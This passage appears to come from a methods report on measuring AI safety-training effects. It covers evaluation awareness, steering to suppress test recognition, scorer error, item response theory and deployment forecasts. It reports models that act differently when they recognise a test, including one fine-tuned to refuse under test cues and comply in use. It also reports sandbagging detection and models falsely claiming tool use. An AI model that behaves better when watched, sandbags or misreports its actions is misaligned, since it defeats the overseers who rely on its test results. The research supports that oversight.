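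Measuring the differential requires a scorer that treats the same reply alike in both contexts, since a difference in accuracy could create a false differential. Vishwarupe and colleagues also define a normalised version, which divides the differential by the pooled standard deviation. For single answers in the invented case, the normalised version rises from 0.20 to 0.66. Like other standardised effects, it depends on how many answers the developer averages.

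The main proof concerns a test that mixes test-like contexts with contexts that resemble real use and reports one average. For example, half the contexts might be of each kind.

1. One model always shows the behaviour in test-like contexts and never in contexts like real use. Its average is 50%, and its Evaluation Differential is 100 points.
2. Another model shows the behaviour half the time in every context. Its average is also 50%, and its Evaluation Differential is zero.

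Both models produce the same average, so no calculation from the average can recover the differential. Running the test more often only measures the 50% more precisely. The simple remedy is to report the two contexts separately. An ordinary benchmark has a worse problem than the mixture in the proof, because it may contain no contexts like real use.

How much a differential matters depends on the claim. "The model can give this dangerous answer" remains true if the model gave it in a test, however artificial the test was. A claim about how often the model does something becomes weaker, but the direction of the differential still puts a limit on the rate in use. If recognition only ever adds refusals, φ is an upper limit on θ. A claim that the rate in use meets a threshold can be false even if the test result met it comfortably. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' example, a model schemes in 5%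 of tests, and the developer claims that it does so in at most 10% of real use. If the differential is −20 points, the rate in use is 5 + 20, or 25%. The invented developer would make the same mistake by using the 80% test result to promise users a refusal rate of at least 75%.

Nobody can estimate the differential when the task has no counterpart in real use. This is often true of scenarios invented to tempt a model into misbehaving. In such cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the claim about real use undetermined.

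### Models that no test can tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether any finite behavioural test could establish how a model would behave everywhere. Two models could respond identically to everything a test can contain, given the cues available during the test, but differently elsewhere. The probability of a test transcript depends on the tester's prompts, the cues and the model's replies, and these have the same probabilities for both models. Each possible set of results is therefore as likely from one model as from the other, so no analysis of the results can tell the models apart.

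This theorem nearly restates its assumptions, and its practical importance depends on whether such pairs of models exist. One of Santos-Grueiro's two demonstrations uses a simulated grid in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. Guardrails surround the grid's bridge in every test layout but in only half of the layouts that represent real use. In 100,000 test episodes, a cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time, and an agent that takes shortcuts when it sees few guardrails failed 0.008% of the time. In the layouts that represent real use, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other agent failed 48.4% of the time.

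For the other demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to print a "refuse" label when the system prompt signalled a test and a "comply" label when it signalled real use. On new requests with the same two system prompts, it printed the right label every time. But in 1,440 cases with a reworded signal of real use, it printed "comply" once, "refuse" 501 times, and no valid label in the rest. So a language model can learn to switch its output on a cue, with training on a single inexpensive graphics processor, but this one learned particular words rather than a general idea of a test. Because it was deliberately trained to switch, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary safety training has the same result.

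The theorem also does not rule out using evidence other than test results, or assumptions that exclude extreme differences between test and use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three ways to reduce the problem itself: making tests resemble deployment, limiting what models learn about tests in training, and suppressing recognition. A developer who receives a finished model can use only the first and third.

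### More realistic prompts

In the invented example, the false effect is (1 − θ) times the change in the recognition rate a. If more realistic prompts cut recognition from 20% to 4% for the original model and from 60% to 12% for the trained one, φ would be 52% before training and 56% after, so the false effect would shrink from 20 percentage points to 4.

Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card reports how well different kinds of audit scenario pass for real coding sessions. Anthropic used internal measurements of recognition and asked the model to rate how likely each transcript was to be a test. Both measures distinguished fully invented conversations from real sessions. The result depended on the measure for scenarios built from real sessions or run in a working coding environment. Building tests from material that people really sent is therefore promising, though AISI's 95% result shows that a synthetic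 copy of real data may still be detectably different.

Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much such differences can matter. Let I be the information that the available cues carry about whether the model is in a test or in use, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For refusals, the limit is

|φ − θ| ≤ √(2I)

A yes-or-no cue that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.02 nats, so it allows a gap of at most 20 points. A cue that is right 95% of the time carries about 0.49 nats and allows a gap of 99 points, which is too loose a limit to be useful. If tests and real use were indistinguishable, the gap would be zero. But a developer can't observe I directly. A model that fails to tell tests from real use when asked may still respond to cues that it didn't mention or that the question didn't bring out.

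### Paired framings

A developer can add cues on purpose instead of trying to remove them. The model gets each request twice, once with a sentence suggesting a test and once with a sentence suggesting real use. If the two refusal rates differ, the model's behaviour depends on the cue. A framing that stopped the model from ever recognising the test would give a refusal rate of 50% for both versions of the invented model and show that training had no effect.

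Nayan and colleagues tried this on 35 models with harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection. With the original wording, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it added that the situation was real. Such framings are hard to interpret because each added sentence lowered compliance by about 5 to 6 percentage points, yet a comparison of only the two altered prompts would suggest that recognition hardly mattered.

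One explanation is that saying a request is real also raises the stakes, which is a good reason to be careful. Another is that people rarely say their requests are real, so the sentence may itself suggest a test. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A developer who uses paired framings should therefore include the original wording and several versions of each sentence, and compare the gaps before and after training. Equal refusal rates under two framings don't prove that recognition is harmless, because the model may have treated both versions as tests.

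The choice of scorer also affects the measured effect of framing. Nayan and colleagues also scored the replies with a keyword rule, which put compliance at 17.9%, 17.4% and 17.3% under the same three wordings. Of 140 comparisons between a model's original and reframed prompts, 21 were statistically significant with a language-model judge but only 1 with the keyword rule, so a developer using keywords would have concluded that framing made no difference.

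### Suppressing recognition inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition of a test. They record the model's internal activity on prompts that suggest a test and on prompts that suggest real use, and take the difference. They then subtract this difference from the model's activity while it runs. This method, called steering, is meant to make the model act as if it were in real use.

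Partial suppression can be enough to recover θ. Suppose steering cuts the trained model's recognition from 60% to 30%, and φ falls from 80% to 65%. Each 10-point cut in recognition lowers φ by 5 points, so extending the line to zero recognition gives 50%, the true θ. This works only if the developer has measured a correctly, recognition has the same effect on every kind of request, and steering changes nothing else about the model.

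Anthropic has suppressed test recognition in its own audits. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour in that model, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. The ordinary audit may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it would be in use. Anthropic also suggests that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. If so, the same process would protect against misuse in deployment, and suppressing it would make the model look less safe than it is. Measuring how active the suppressed representation is when real users attempt misuse could help distinguish between these explanations.

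Suppression may also stop a model from mentioning the test without stopping it from recognising the test. According to thezvi, steering reduced stated recognition in Opus 4.6 but, depending on the measure, had little effect on unstated recognition. If that happened to the invented model, φ would stay at 80% while remarks about testing disappeared, and the developer would wrongly conclude that recognition had played no part. Zhuang and Aranguri saw something similar when they cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before it mentioned a test and let it continue. The model made the same kind of remark in 66% of the continuations, so the cause lay in the prompt and the earlier reasoning rather than in the removed sentence.

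In their experiments, steering away from recognition also changed which kind of recognition remained. The share of remarks that didn't specify what the test was for rose from 18.5% to 41.9%, while the share about safety fell only from 43.9% to 37.7%, within the margin of error. A large fall in the total could therefore leave the remarks about safety, which are most closely tied to refusal, almost as common as before. Zhuang and Aranguri also cite work in which steering with unrelated differences suppressed recognition as effectively as steering with the intended one. A developer should repeat the experiment with random changes of the same size, as Nayan and colleagues did. They found that the targeted steering affected three other tasks but the random changes didn't.

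### Comparing only transcripts without stated recognition

Discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test and comparing the rest can mislead, because training changes which transcripts remain. This is true even if the model always says when it recognises a test.

Suppose half of the developer's prompts are blatant and half are subtle. Of the prompts it doesn't recognise as tests, the model refuses 80% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones, both before and after training. The original model recognises 20% of each kind as tests. The trained model recognises 90% of the blatant prompts and 30% of the subtle ones.

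| Transcripts left, per 100 prompts | Blatant | Subtle | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Trained model | 5 | 35 | 27.5% |

Training now appears to have cut refusals by more than 22 points, although the model's disposition to refuse hasn't changed. Discarding transcripts has removed most of the prompts that the trained model would have refused anyway. In this example, the developer can correct the estimate by calculating the refusal rate for each kind of prompt and weighting the two equally, which gives 50% before and after training. This correction fails if recognition also depends on features that nobody recorded. It also can't include prompts that the trained model always recognises as tests, because no transcripts of them remain.

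Unstated recognition can also bias the comparison in the other direction. In the earlier case, a rises from 20% to 60% for all kinds of prompt. If the original model mentions every test it recognises and the trained model mentions only a third, then 80 of every 100 transcripts from the trained model don't mention a test. In 40 of these, the model silently recognised the test and refused. In the other 40, it didn't recognise the test, and it refused 20 times. The refusal rate among the 80 is therefore 75%, compared with 50% among the original model's remaining transcripts. Discarding the transcripts that mention a test increases the false effect from 20 points to 25.

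Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge the same difficulty in their results. They compared kinds of recognition only among answers that mentioned a test, and steering had changed which answers those were, so they couldn't tell whether steering had changed the model's view of a given test or only removed some answers from the comparison.

It is safer to keep every transcript and report the recognition rate next to the refusal rate. A developer who wants to compare only the transcripts in which the model doesn't recognise the test can run each prompt many times and compare answers to the same prompt, which at least removes differences between prompts.

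### Bounds

A developer who can identify the recognised prompts but doesn't know how the model would have answered them otherwise can still calculate a range for θ. In the original example, the model doesn't recognise 80 of every 100 prompts, and it refuses 40 of those 80. Without recognition, it might have refused anywhere from none to all of the other 20, so θ is between 40% and 60%. The trained model doesn't recognise 40 prompts and refuses 20 of them. It might have refused anywhere from none to all of the other 60, so its θ is between 20% and 80%. The effect of training is therefore between −40 and +40 points. Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range rather than a single number.

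An extra assumption can narrow the range. Models seem to recognise blatant or extreme requests most easily, and they would probably refuse those at least as often as the rest. If so, θ is at least 50% for both versions, and the effect is between −10 and +30 points. This range still includes zero, and more prompts of the same kind would not narrow it further.

It may be easier to judge a tipping point, the recognition rate at which recognition would explain the whole increase. If the original model recognised 20% of the prompts and refused all of those, the trained model would have to recognise 60%. If careful measurement puts its recognition at 25%, its θ is (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75, or 73%, and most of the gain is real. Searching for remarks about being tested can't show this by itself, because it gives only a lower limit on recognition.

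Bounds are much more useful when the prompts are realistic, because the model recognises fewer of them as tests and the width of the worst-case range is the sum of the recognition rates before and after training. If the model recognises 4% of prompts before training and 12% after, and refuses 50% of the rest both times, the range shrinks from 80 points to 16, and the effect must lie between −8 and +8 points.

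## Combining several tests when true labels are missing

Most of the corrections for scoring error described earlier depend on people reading replies. A developer with no human labels can still learn something about accuracy by running several imperfect tests and studying how much they agree. The developer can estimate two scorers' error rates by comparing their scores on the same replies, and can check whether a single trait explains the pattern of refusals across hundreds of prompts. Both methods rely on assumptions instead of labels, and training can make those assumptions false.

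### Agreement between two judges

Suppose two judges label the same replies, each is wrong about a share e of them, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

The two scorers in Kireyev's study of chat logs agreed on 89% of replies. Setting the formula equal to 0.89 gives e = (1 − √0.78)/2, or 5.8%, so each scorer would be right about 94% of the time. The equation has a second solution, in which each is wrong about 94% of the time, so the developer must also assume that the scorers do better than chance.

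If two judges agree on 89% of replies but aren't equally accurate, one could be perfect and the other right 89% of the time. Whether their errors are independent matters more than whether they are equally accurate. If both conditions hold, the two judges are wrong together on only 0.3% of replies. But if both misread the same 10% of replies, and each also gets another 5.5% wrong alone, each is right just 84.5% of the time, and they still agree on 89%.

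If we treated the stronger judge as always right, its mistakes would count against the other scorer, just as errors in human labels do, and the other scorer's error rate would appear to be 11%. Walter and Irwig warn medical researchers against making this assumption, giving the example of a senior clinician whom everyone believes to be right.

Asking one judge the same question many times doesn't solve the problem either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports on a small model that accepted 88% of right answers and 79% of wrong ones. Its labels carry a little information (Youden's J is 0.09), but a majority vote over many repeats would accept nearly everything.

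### Before and after training as two populations

*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to estimate the accuracy of two medical tests when neither is known to be reliable. Doctors give both tests to the same people in two populations with different rates of the disease. In the refusal example, the tests are two scorers and the populations are the model's replies before and after training.

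Each reply gets one of four combinations of labels. The four shares add up to 100%, so each version supplies three independent proportions, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each scorer, and the true refusal rate before and after training. For example, the share of replies that both scorers label as refusals is

φ · Se₁ · Se₂ + (1 − φ)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

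In this example, the first scorer is the usual one, with Se 0.90 and Sp 0.85, and the second has Se 0.85 and Sp 0.90. The developer knows none of these figures and sees only the shares below.

| Labelled as a refusal by | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Both scorers | 46.5% | 61.5% |
| The first only | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| The second only | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Neither | 31.5% | 16.5% |

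The true effect, d, can be worked out by hand.

1. The first scorer's rate rises from 60% to 75%, and the second's from 55% to 70%. Each rise equals that scorer's J times d, so J₁ · J₂ · d² = 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.0225.
2. If the two scorers' labels were unrelated, both would label 0.60 × 0.55, or 33%, of the original model's replies as refusals. The actual share is 13.5 points higher. For the trained model, the excess is 9 points. In each case the excess equals J₁ · J₂ · φ(1 − φ).
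3. Dividing each excess by 0.0225 gives φ(1 − φ) = 6d² before training and 4d² after it.
4. With both J values positive, only a starting rate of 60% and an effect of 20 points satisfy both equations. Each J is then 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, and the sensitivities and specificities follow.

With 2,000 independent replies from each version, the standard error of the effect would be about 1.9 points, even without anyone reading the replies. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) adapts the method to machine classifiers that work on a continuous stream of unlabelled data.

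The method works only if the two true rates differ. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a schistosomiasis test in African livestock, the researchers planned to treat slaughtered and live animals as two populations. The infection turned out to be about equally common in both, so they merged the two groups and relied partly on prior beliefs about one test's accuracy. If safety training changes nothing, the two columns of the table are identical, and the developer has three equations for five unknowns.

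The method also assumes that each scorer has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, and differential error violates this assumption. Suppose both scorers are 3 points less sensitive to the trained model's refusals than to the original model's. The equations then give refusal rates of 68% and 84%, an effect of 16 points. The original model's rate is wrong by 8 points, although the model and its labels haven't changed, because the method uses both versions to estimate every unknown. The implied sensitivities (0.85 and 0.80) and specificities (0.94 and 0.99) look plausible.

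A larger violation is sometimes easier to notice. In the soft-refusal case, the first scorer's rate falls from 60% to 59%, while the second scorer's rate rises from 55% to 70% if it handles soft refusals normally. With equal error rates and positive J values, both rates must move in the same direction, so the equations have no solution and the developer knows that something is wrong.

With a third scorer, the developer can solve for each version of the model separately and no longer has to assume that the scorers' error rates stay the same after training. Three scorers produce eight combinations of labels, which give seven independent proportions, and each version has seven unknowns. But all three scorers must make independent errors.

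### Blind spots that scorers share

Two scorers are independent here if, once the developer knows whether a reply is a refusal, one scorer's label doesn't help predict the other's. Language-model judges are unlikely to meet this condition, because the same replies are difficult for them to label.

Suppose the trained model's 80 refusals per 100 replies include 10 silent ones, in which it changes the subject, and both scorers label silent refusals exactly as they label ordinary answers. The label counts are then identical to those from a model that refuses 70% of requests, none of them silently. Hui and Walter's method gives refusal rates of 60% before training and 70% after it, so the estimated effect is 10 percentage points when the true effect is 20. The estimated error rates are also wrong for refusals as a whole, because they cover only the kind that the two scorers can recognise. A third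 scorer that caught the silent refusals would disagree with the other two and would probably look like the least accurate.

*Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* is a study of four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers added terms that allow their errors to be related. They treated these errors as independent of those of the other two tests, which looked for the bacterium itself. Each added term is another unknown to estimate, so this approach needs more tests or some outside knowledge.

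Two judges that read the same reply are like the two related tests, so a scorer that uses different evidence, such as software that checks whether the instructions in a reply work, would be more valuable than a third judge. But if people can label even a hundred randomly chosen replies from each version, PPI++ is safer than any of these methods, because it doesn't depend on how the scorers' errors are related.

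### Inferring a trait from many prompts

Latent class methods such as Hui and Walter's sort individual replies into hidden groups. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, instead places each test-taker on a hidden scale. Applied to refusals, it treats each prompt as a test item and gives the model a position t on a scale of caution. (Papers in this field usually write θ for the position, which in the notation used here is a rate.) The most common version gives the probability that the model refuses prompt j as

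P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

Here b is the prompt's difficulty, the position at which a model refuses the prompt half the time. The prompt's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of refusal rises around that position. Both differ between prompts.

Suppose a is 1.5 and training moves the model from t = 0 to t = 1. On a prompt with a difficulty of 0, refusals rise from 50% to 82%. On a blatant prompt with a difficulty of −3, they rise from 98.9% to 99.8%. The same change in the trait can therefore raise the refusal rate by 32 points or by about 1 point, depending on the prompt. Estimating t avoids this dependence on the prompts, provided the curve fits. An answer to a prompt provides a² · P(1 − P) of information about t, so at t = 0 one answer to the first prompt provides about as much information as 23 answers to the blatant one.

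### When too much caution also fails an item

On this curve, a higher t always means a better result. That suits refusals of plainly harmful requests, but not a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Models at both extremes can fail that question, since a reckless one might explain how to produce the most gas and an overcautious one might refuse to give the safety warning.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose a two-sided curve for such items in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. Each item has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the probability of a correct response is

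P = A · σ(a(t − l)) · σ(a(u − t))

where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the range. The slope a gets steeper for narrow ranges, which keeps the probability close to one half at each limit. Their illustration is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average. On a scale of risk aversion, they put the limits at −3 and 1, so only an extremely reckless agent would take the long shot, but slight overcaution is enough to make an agent settle for the $10.

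If the cleaning question has limits of −1 and 1 and training moves a model from one limit to the other, the model answers correctly about half the time before and after training. The pass rate shows no effect, although the failures change from dangerous answers to needless refusals. Items with different limits would reveal the change.

A language model sets each item's limits by applying a written scale from −3 to 3, so the method doesn't need results from a large pool of other models. The team tested it by giving 12 models system prompts that pushed them towards or away from each of four propensities in graded steps. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the estimates correlated at 0.9 or higher with the intended push. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities to capabilities raised AUROC by only 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor, and made no detectable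 difference otherwise.

The limits contain measurement error. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which extends the method to 28 propensities, the annotating model recovered the intended limits exactly for 30.5% of 8,374 items and placed both limits within one level of the intended ones for 83.2%. An error of one level is large on a seven-level scale. It only partly cancels in a comparison of a model before and after training, because the two versions of the model may lie near the limits of different items.

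### One safety score or several

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the one-sided curve to eight safety benchmarks, using answers from 192 language models to more than 5,000 prompts. They estimated each model's position on each benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for a smaller number of factors that would explain the eight positions. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

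They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but their criteria give conflicting results on the third, which is based on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that used string matching to score replies. Their scores could therefore be correlated partly because of shared scoring errors, since a model that words its refusals unusually would score badly on both.

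The refusal factor is more informative for a developer. Scores on HarmBench, which tests models with harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on the similar SORRY-Bench. Both had correlations of between −0.77 and −0.67 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Training that makes a model refuse more of everything would improve its first two scores and worsen the third, so an average of the three may barely change. If the developer used only HarmBench, the same training would look like a success.

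Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built short tests from the most informative prompts. For three of the benchmarks, choosing about ten prompts based on a model's earlier answers predicted its full score with 18% to 34% less error than choosing ten at random. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer, and at 50 prompts random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A developer could use such tests to monitor many checkpoints with fewer prompts, but the tests predict the full benchmark score, so they reproduce any flaws in that benchmark.

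### Response bias

Some people tend to agree with any statement, so psychologists include reversed items in questionnaires. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who habitually agrees will say yes to both.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, uses this to separate traits from response bias in 56 models. It describes a response as

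response = m ± (trait − m) + bias + noise

where m is the midpoint of the answer scale, and the sign is plus for ordinary items and minus for reversed ones. A difference in the trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and a difference in bias moves them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between the two averages across respondents, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

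For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among about 21,000 people and +0.68 among the models, so bias accounts for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five traits of the personality questionnaire, bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% between models. The team also used 24 measures of risk preference, some of them behavioural tasks. The models' answers looked highly consistent on instruments with few or no reversed items, but that consistency disappeared on balanced ones.

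The ten commercial models showed less bias than the open ones but still more than the average person. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Repeated questionnaires produced profiles with stable information about each model, though the profiles varied with the language and the trait. This is compatible with the findings of Meyer and colleagues, who found that response biases were also stable within a model, so a stable profile doesn't have to reflect a trait.

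These percentages describe questionnaires and choice tasks and don't apply to refusal rates, but the same design problem arises there. A test with only harmful requests is like a questionnaire without reversed items, because it can't distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses readily. Harmless requests that look dangerous can serve as the reversed items. Suppose training raises the invented model's refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80%, and its refusals of harmless look-alikes from 5% to 25%. The gap stays at 55 points. The 20-point effect is real, but the model has become more willing to refuse in general and no better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

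### Whether items keep their meaning

The developer can compare positions before and after training only if each prompt has the same a and b for both versions of the model. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. A prompt violates it if two models with the same general caution refuse the prompt at different rates because only one has had the training.

A developer can check this by first estimating both models' positions from a set of anchor prompts, chosen because training is unlikely to have affected them in any special way. The developer then uses those positions to predict each model's refusal rate on every remaining prompt. Suppose the estimated positions are 0.5 for the original model and 1.5 for the trained model. A request for instructions on hot-wiring a car has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1, so the predicted refusal rate rises from 50% to 73%. The original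 model refuses the request 50% of the time, as predicted, but the trained model refuses in 98 of 100 answers, more than five standard errors above the prediction.

The developer finds that the training examples included a nearly identical request. The model's refusal after training shows that it has learned that example, but is weak evidence of its caution with other requests. If a tenth of the prompts had the same fault, they would add 2.5 points to the apparent training effect. The developer should remove the faulty prompts from both sides of the comparison. The check doesn't identify the cause of a failure, which could also be a scorer that misreads the new replies or a prompt that the trained model recognises as a test.

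Item response theory can also expose mistakes in a test's answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged an item that listed a refusal as the preferred reply to "How do I beat my wife in checkers?"

Testing hundreds of prompts for differences between groups of models will produce false alarms. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, which looked for HarmBench prompts that work differently for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after matching the models on overall refusal score. They simulated 5,000 sets of results with no such differences and set a threshold that the most extreme prompt would exceed in only 5% of them. Of the 398 real prompts, 13 exceeded it.

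HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. Whether a model reproduces a song or a book depends partly on whether it has memorised the text, and the copyright scores were only moderately correlated with the others. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately within each type, the number of flagged prompts fell from 13 to 1. Most of the apparent differences may therefore have come from combining different behaviours in one score. But matching within a type can also hide a real difference that affects the whole type, and the groups had only 21 and 11 models.

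The study compares developers, but a comparison before and after training can go wrong in the same way. If safety training raises refusals of direct requests but does not change refusals of copyright requests, matching on the overall score will make many copyright prompts look faulty. The developer should estimate a separate effect for each type of request before testing individual prompts.

### Unusual patterns of refusal

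A model with an ordinary score can still have an improbable pattern of answers. Suppose a model at a given position is expected to refuse an easy prompt 95% of the time and a difficult one 10% of the time. It has an 85.5% chance (0.95 × 0.90) of refusing only the easy prompt and a 0.5% chance (0.05 × 0.10) of refusing only the difficult one, although both patterns give a score of one out of two. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a whole set of answers is, given the model's estimated position.

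Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether person-fit could detect sandbagging. The term usually means deliberate underperformance on a test, but here system prompts told a model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made it refuse more often. Some prompts applied to every request, some to one category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. Each kind had about 30 runs, and the threshold wrongly flagged 10% of normal models.

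| Where the model changed its behaviour | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| One category of harm | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every request | 35% |

A model that acts more cautious than usual about everything produces the same pattern of answers as a naturally more cautious model, so person-fit usually misses it. Comparing the model's position with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these cases, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of case. However, the models were following instructions, and a model trained to avoid detection might vary its answers more carefully.

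The comparison with an earlier estimate is useful when the model is supposed to be unchanged, for example when a customer suspects that a provider has replaced it. The comparison can't help a developer who has just trained the model, because training is meant to change the trait being estimated. If safety training makes the model better at recognising tests and more cautious when it recognises one, its answers to all the prompts may shift together. The prompts then keep their relative difficulty, the answers still fit the curve, and the estimated trait rises just as it would if the model had become more cautious with users.

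## Checking tests against deployment records and models with known dispositions

A developer can't tell from test answers alone whether a model has become more cautious or better at recognising tests, so it needs evidence from outside the test. To correct the scorer, the developer could use human labels of the replies. For a disposition, the closest equivalents are records of what a model did in deployment and models that researchers have trained to have a known disposition. Deployment records show how the model treats its users, but they are available only after release. The trained models are available earlier, but they may not resemble the model the developer is worried about.

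### Forecasts compared with real traffic

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a method called deployment simulation to try to forecast how often OpenAI's new models would misbehave in ChatGPT, then checked the forecasts against real traffic. Their study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, uses about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026.

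1. Take conversations that users had with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a language-model scorer label that reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool.
4. After release, have the same scorer label the new model's replies to real users.

For nine of the categories, the researchers also had scores from an ordinary safety test built from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The table compares the share of unsafe replies on that test with the number of unsafe replies per 100,000 in actual use.

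| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, on the test | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Hate, in use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime, on the test | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Help with violent crime, in use | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism, on the test | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extremism, in use | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

For hateful content, the test correctly showed the direction of the change in use at all three releases but predicted its size poorly. Each one-point change on the test corresponded to a change of about 6 cases per 100,000 in use at two of the releases and about 1.5 at the other. For help with violent crime, the test showed the wrong direction every time, though the middle change could be chance because it rests on roughly 40 cases for one model and 50 for the next. The extremism test found nothing in any model,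 so it could not detect a change.

Across all nine categories and three releases, the test gave the right direction for 16 of 27 changes and the simulation for 20. Among the 13 changes of at least a factor of 1.5, the test was right about 7 and the simulation about 12. Most tests may do worse than this one, because its prompts come from real conversations, though not a representative sample of them. OpenAI says many of its traditional tests also draw on production traffic.

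Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before seeing the results. The simulation did better than the test-based forecasts in 6 of 9 categories. It had done better in 8 of 9 before the researchers corrected a mistake that had weakened the test-based forecasts, a correction they made after seeing the results. Compared with assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse overall.

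The simulation was most useful for predicting large changes. False claims about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, and the forecast was 198. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, and think that better engineering could remove many of them.

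The reported correlation between predicted and real rates is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is limited evidence of forecasting skill here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 if one simply assumes that nothing would change.

A clearer advantage of the method is that its simulated conversations don't look like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each of six groups of ordinary tests.

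### Limits of deployment records

A forecast can match the rate measured in deployment even when both are wrong, because the same scorer produces both. Suppose a kind of misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the scorer wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other replies. It will report about 20 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real traffic, so the forecast will look accurate although half of the flags are false. Deployment records therefore need a validation sample, just as test results do.

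Users also change over time. In OpenAI's data, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation came from changes to the system prompt. A developer who compares last month's refusal rate with this month's is therefore measuring changes in users, requests and settings as well as the effect of training.

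The developer can solve this by having both versions of the model answer the same saved conversations. For the invented model, the resulting estimate is close to the training effect as the developer defined it. The method covers one reply at a time, so it leaves out how users react to a refusal.

Any sample of traffic can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Privacy also limits the data. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and they left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

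Outside researchers can't see deployment records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and the researchers compared the resulting failure rates with those in real traffic. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but far too rough to estimate a training effect of 20 points. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), because WildChat contains few such tasks.

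### Predicting a change in use from a change in score

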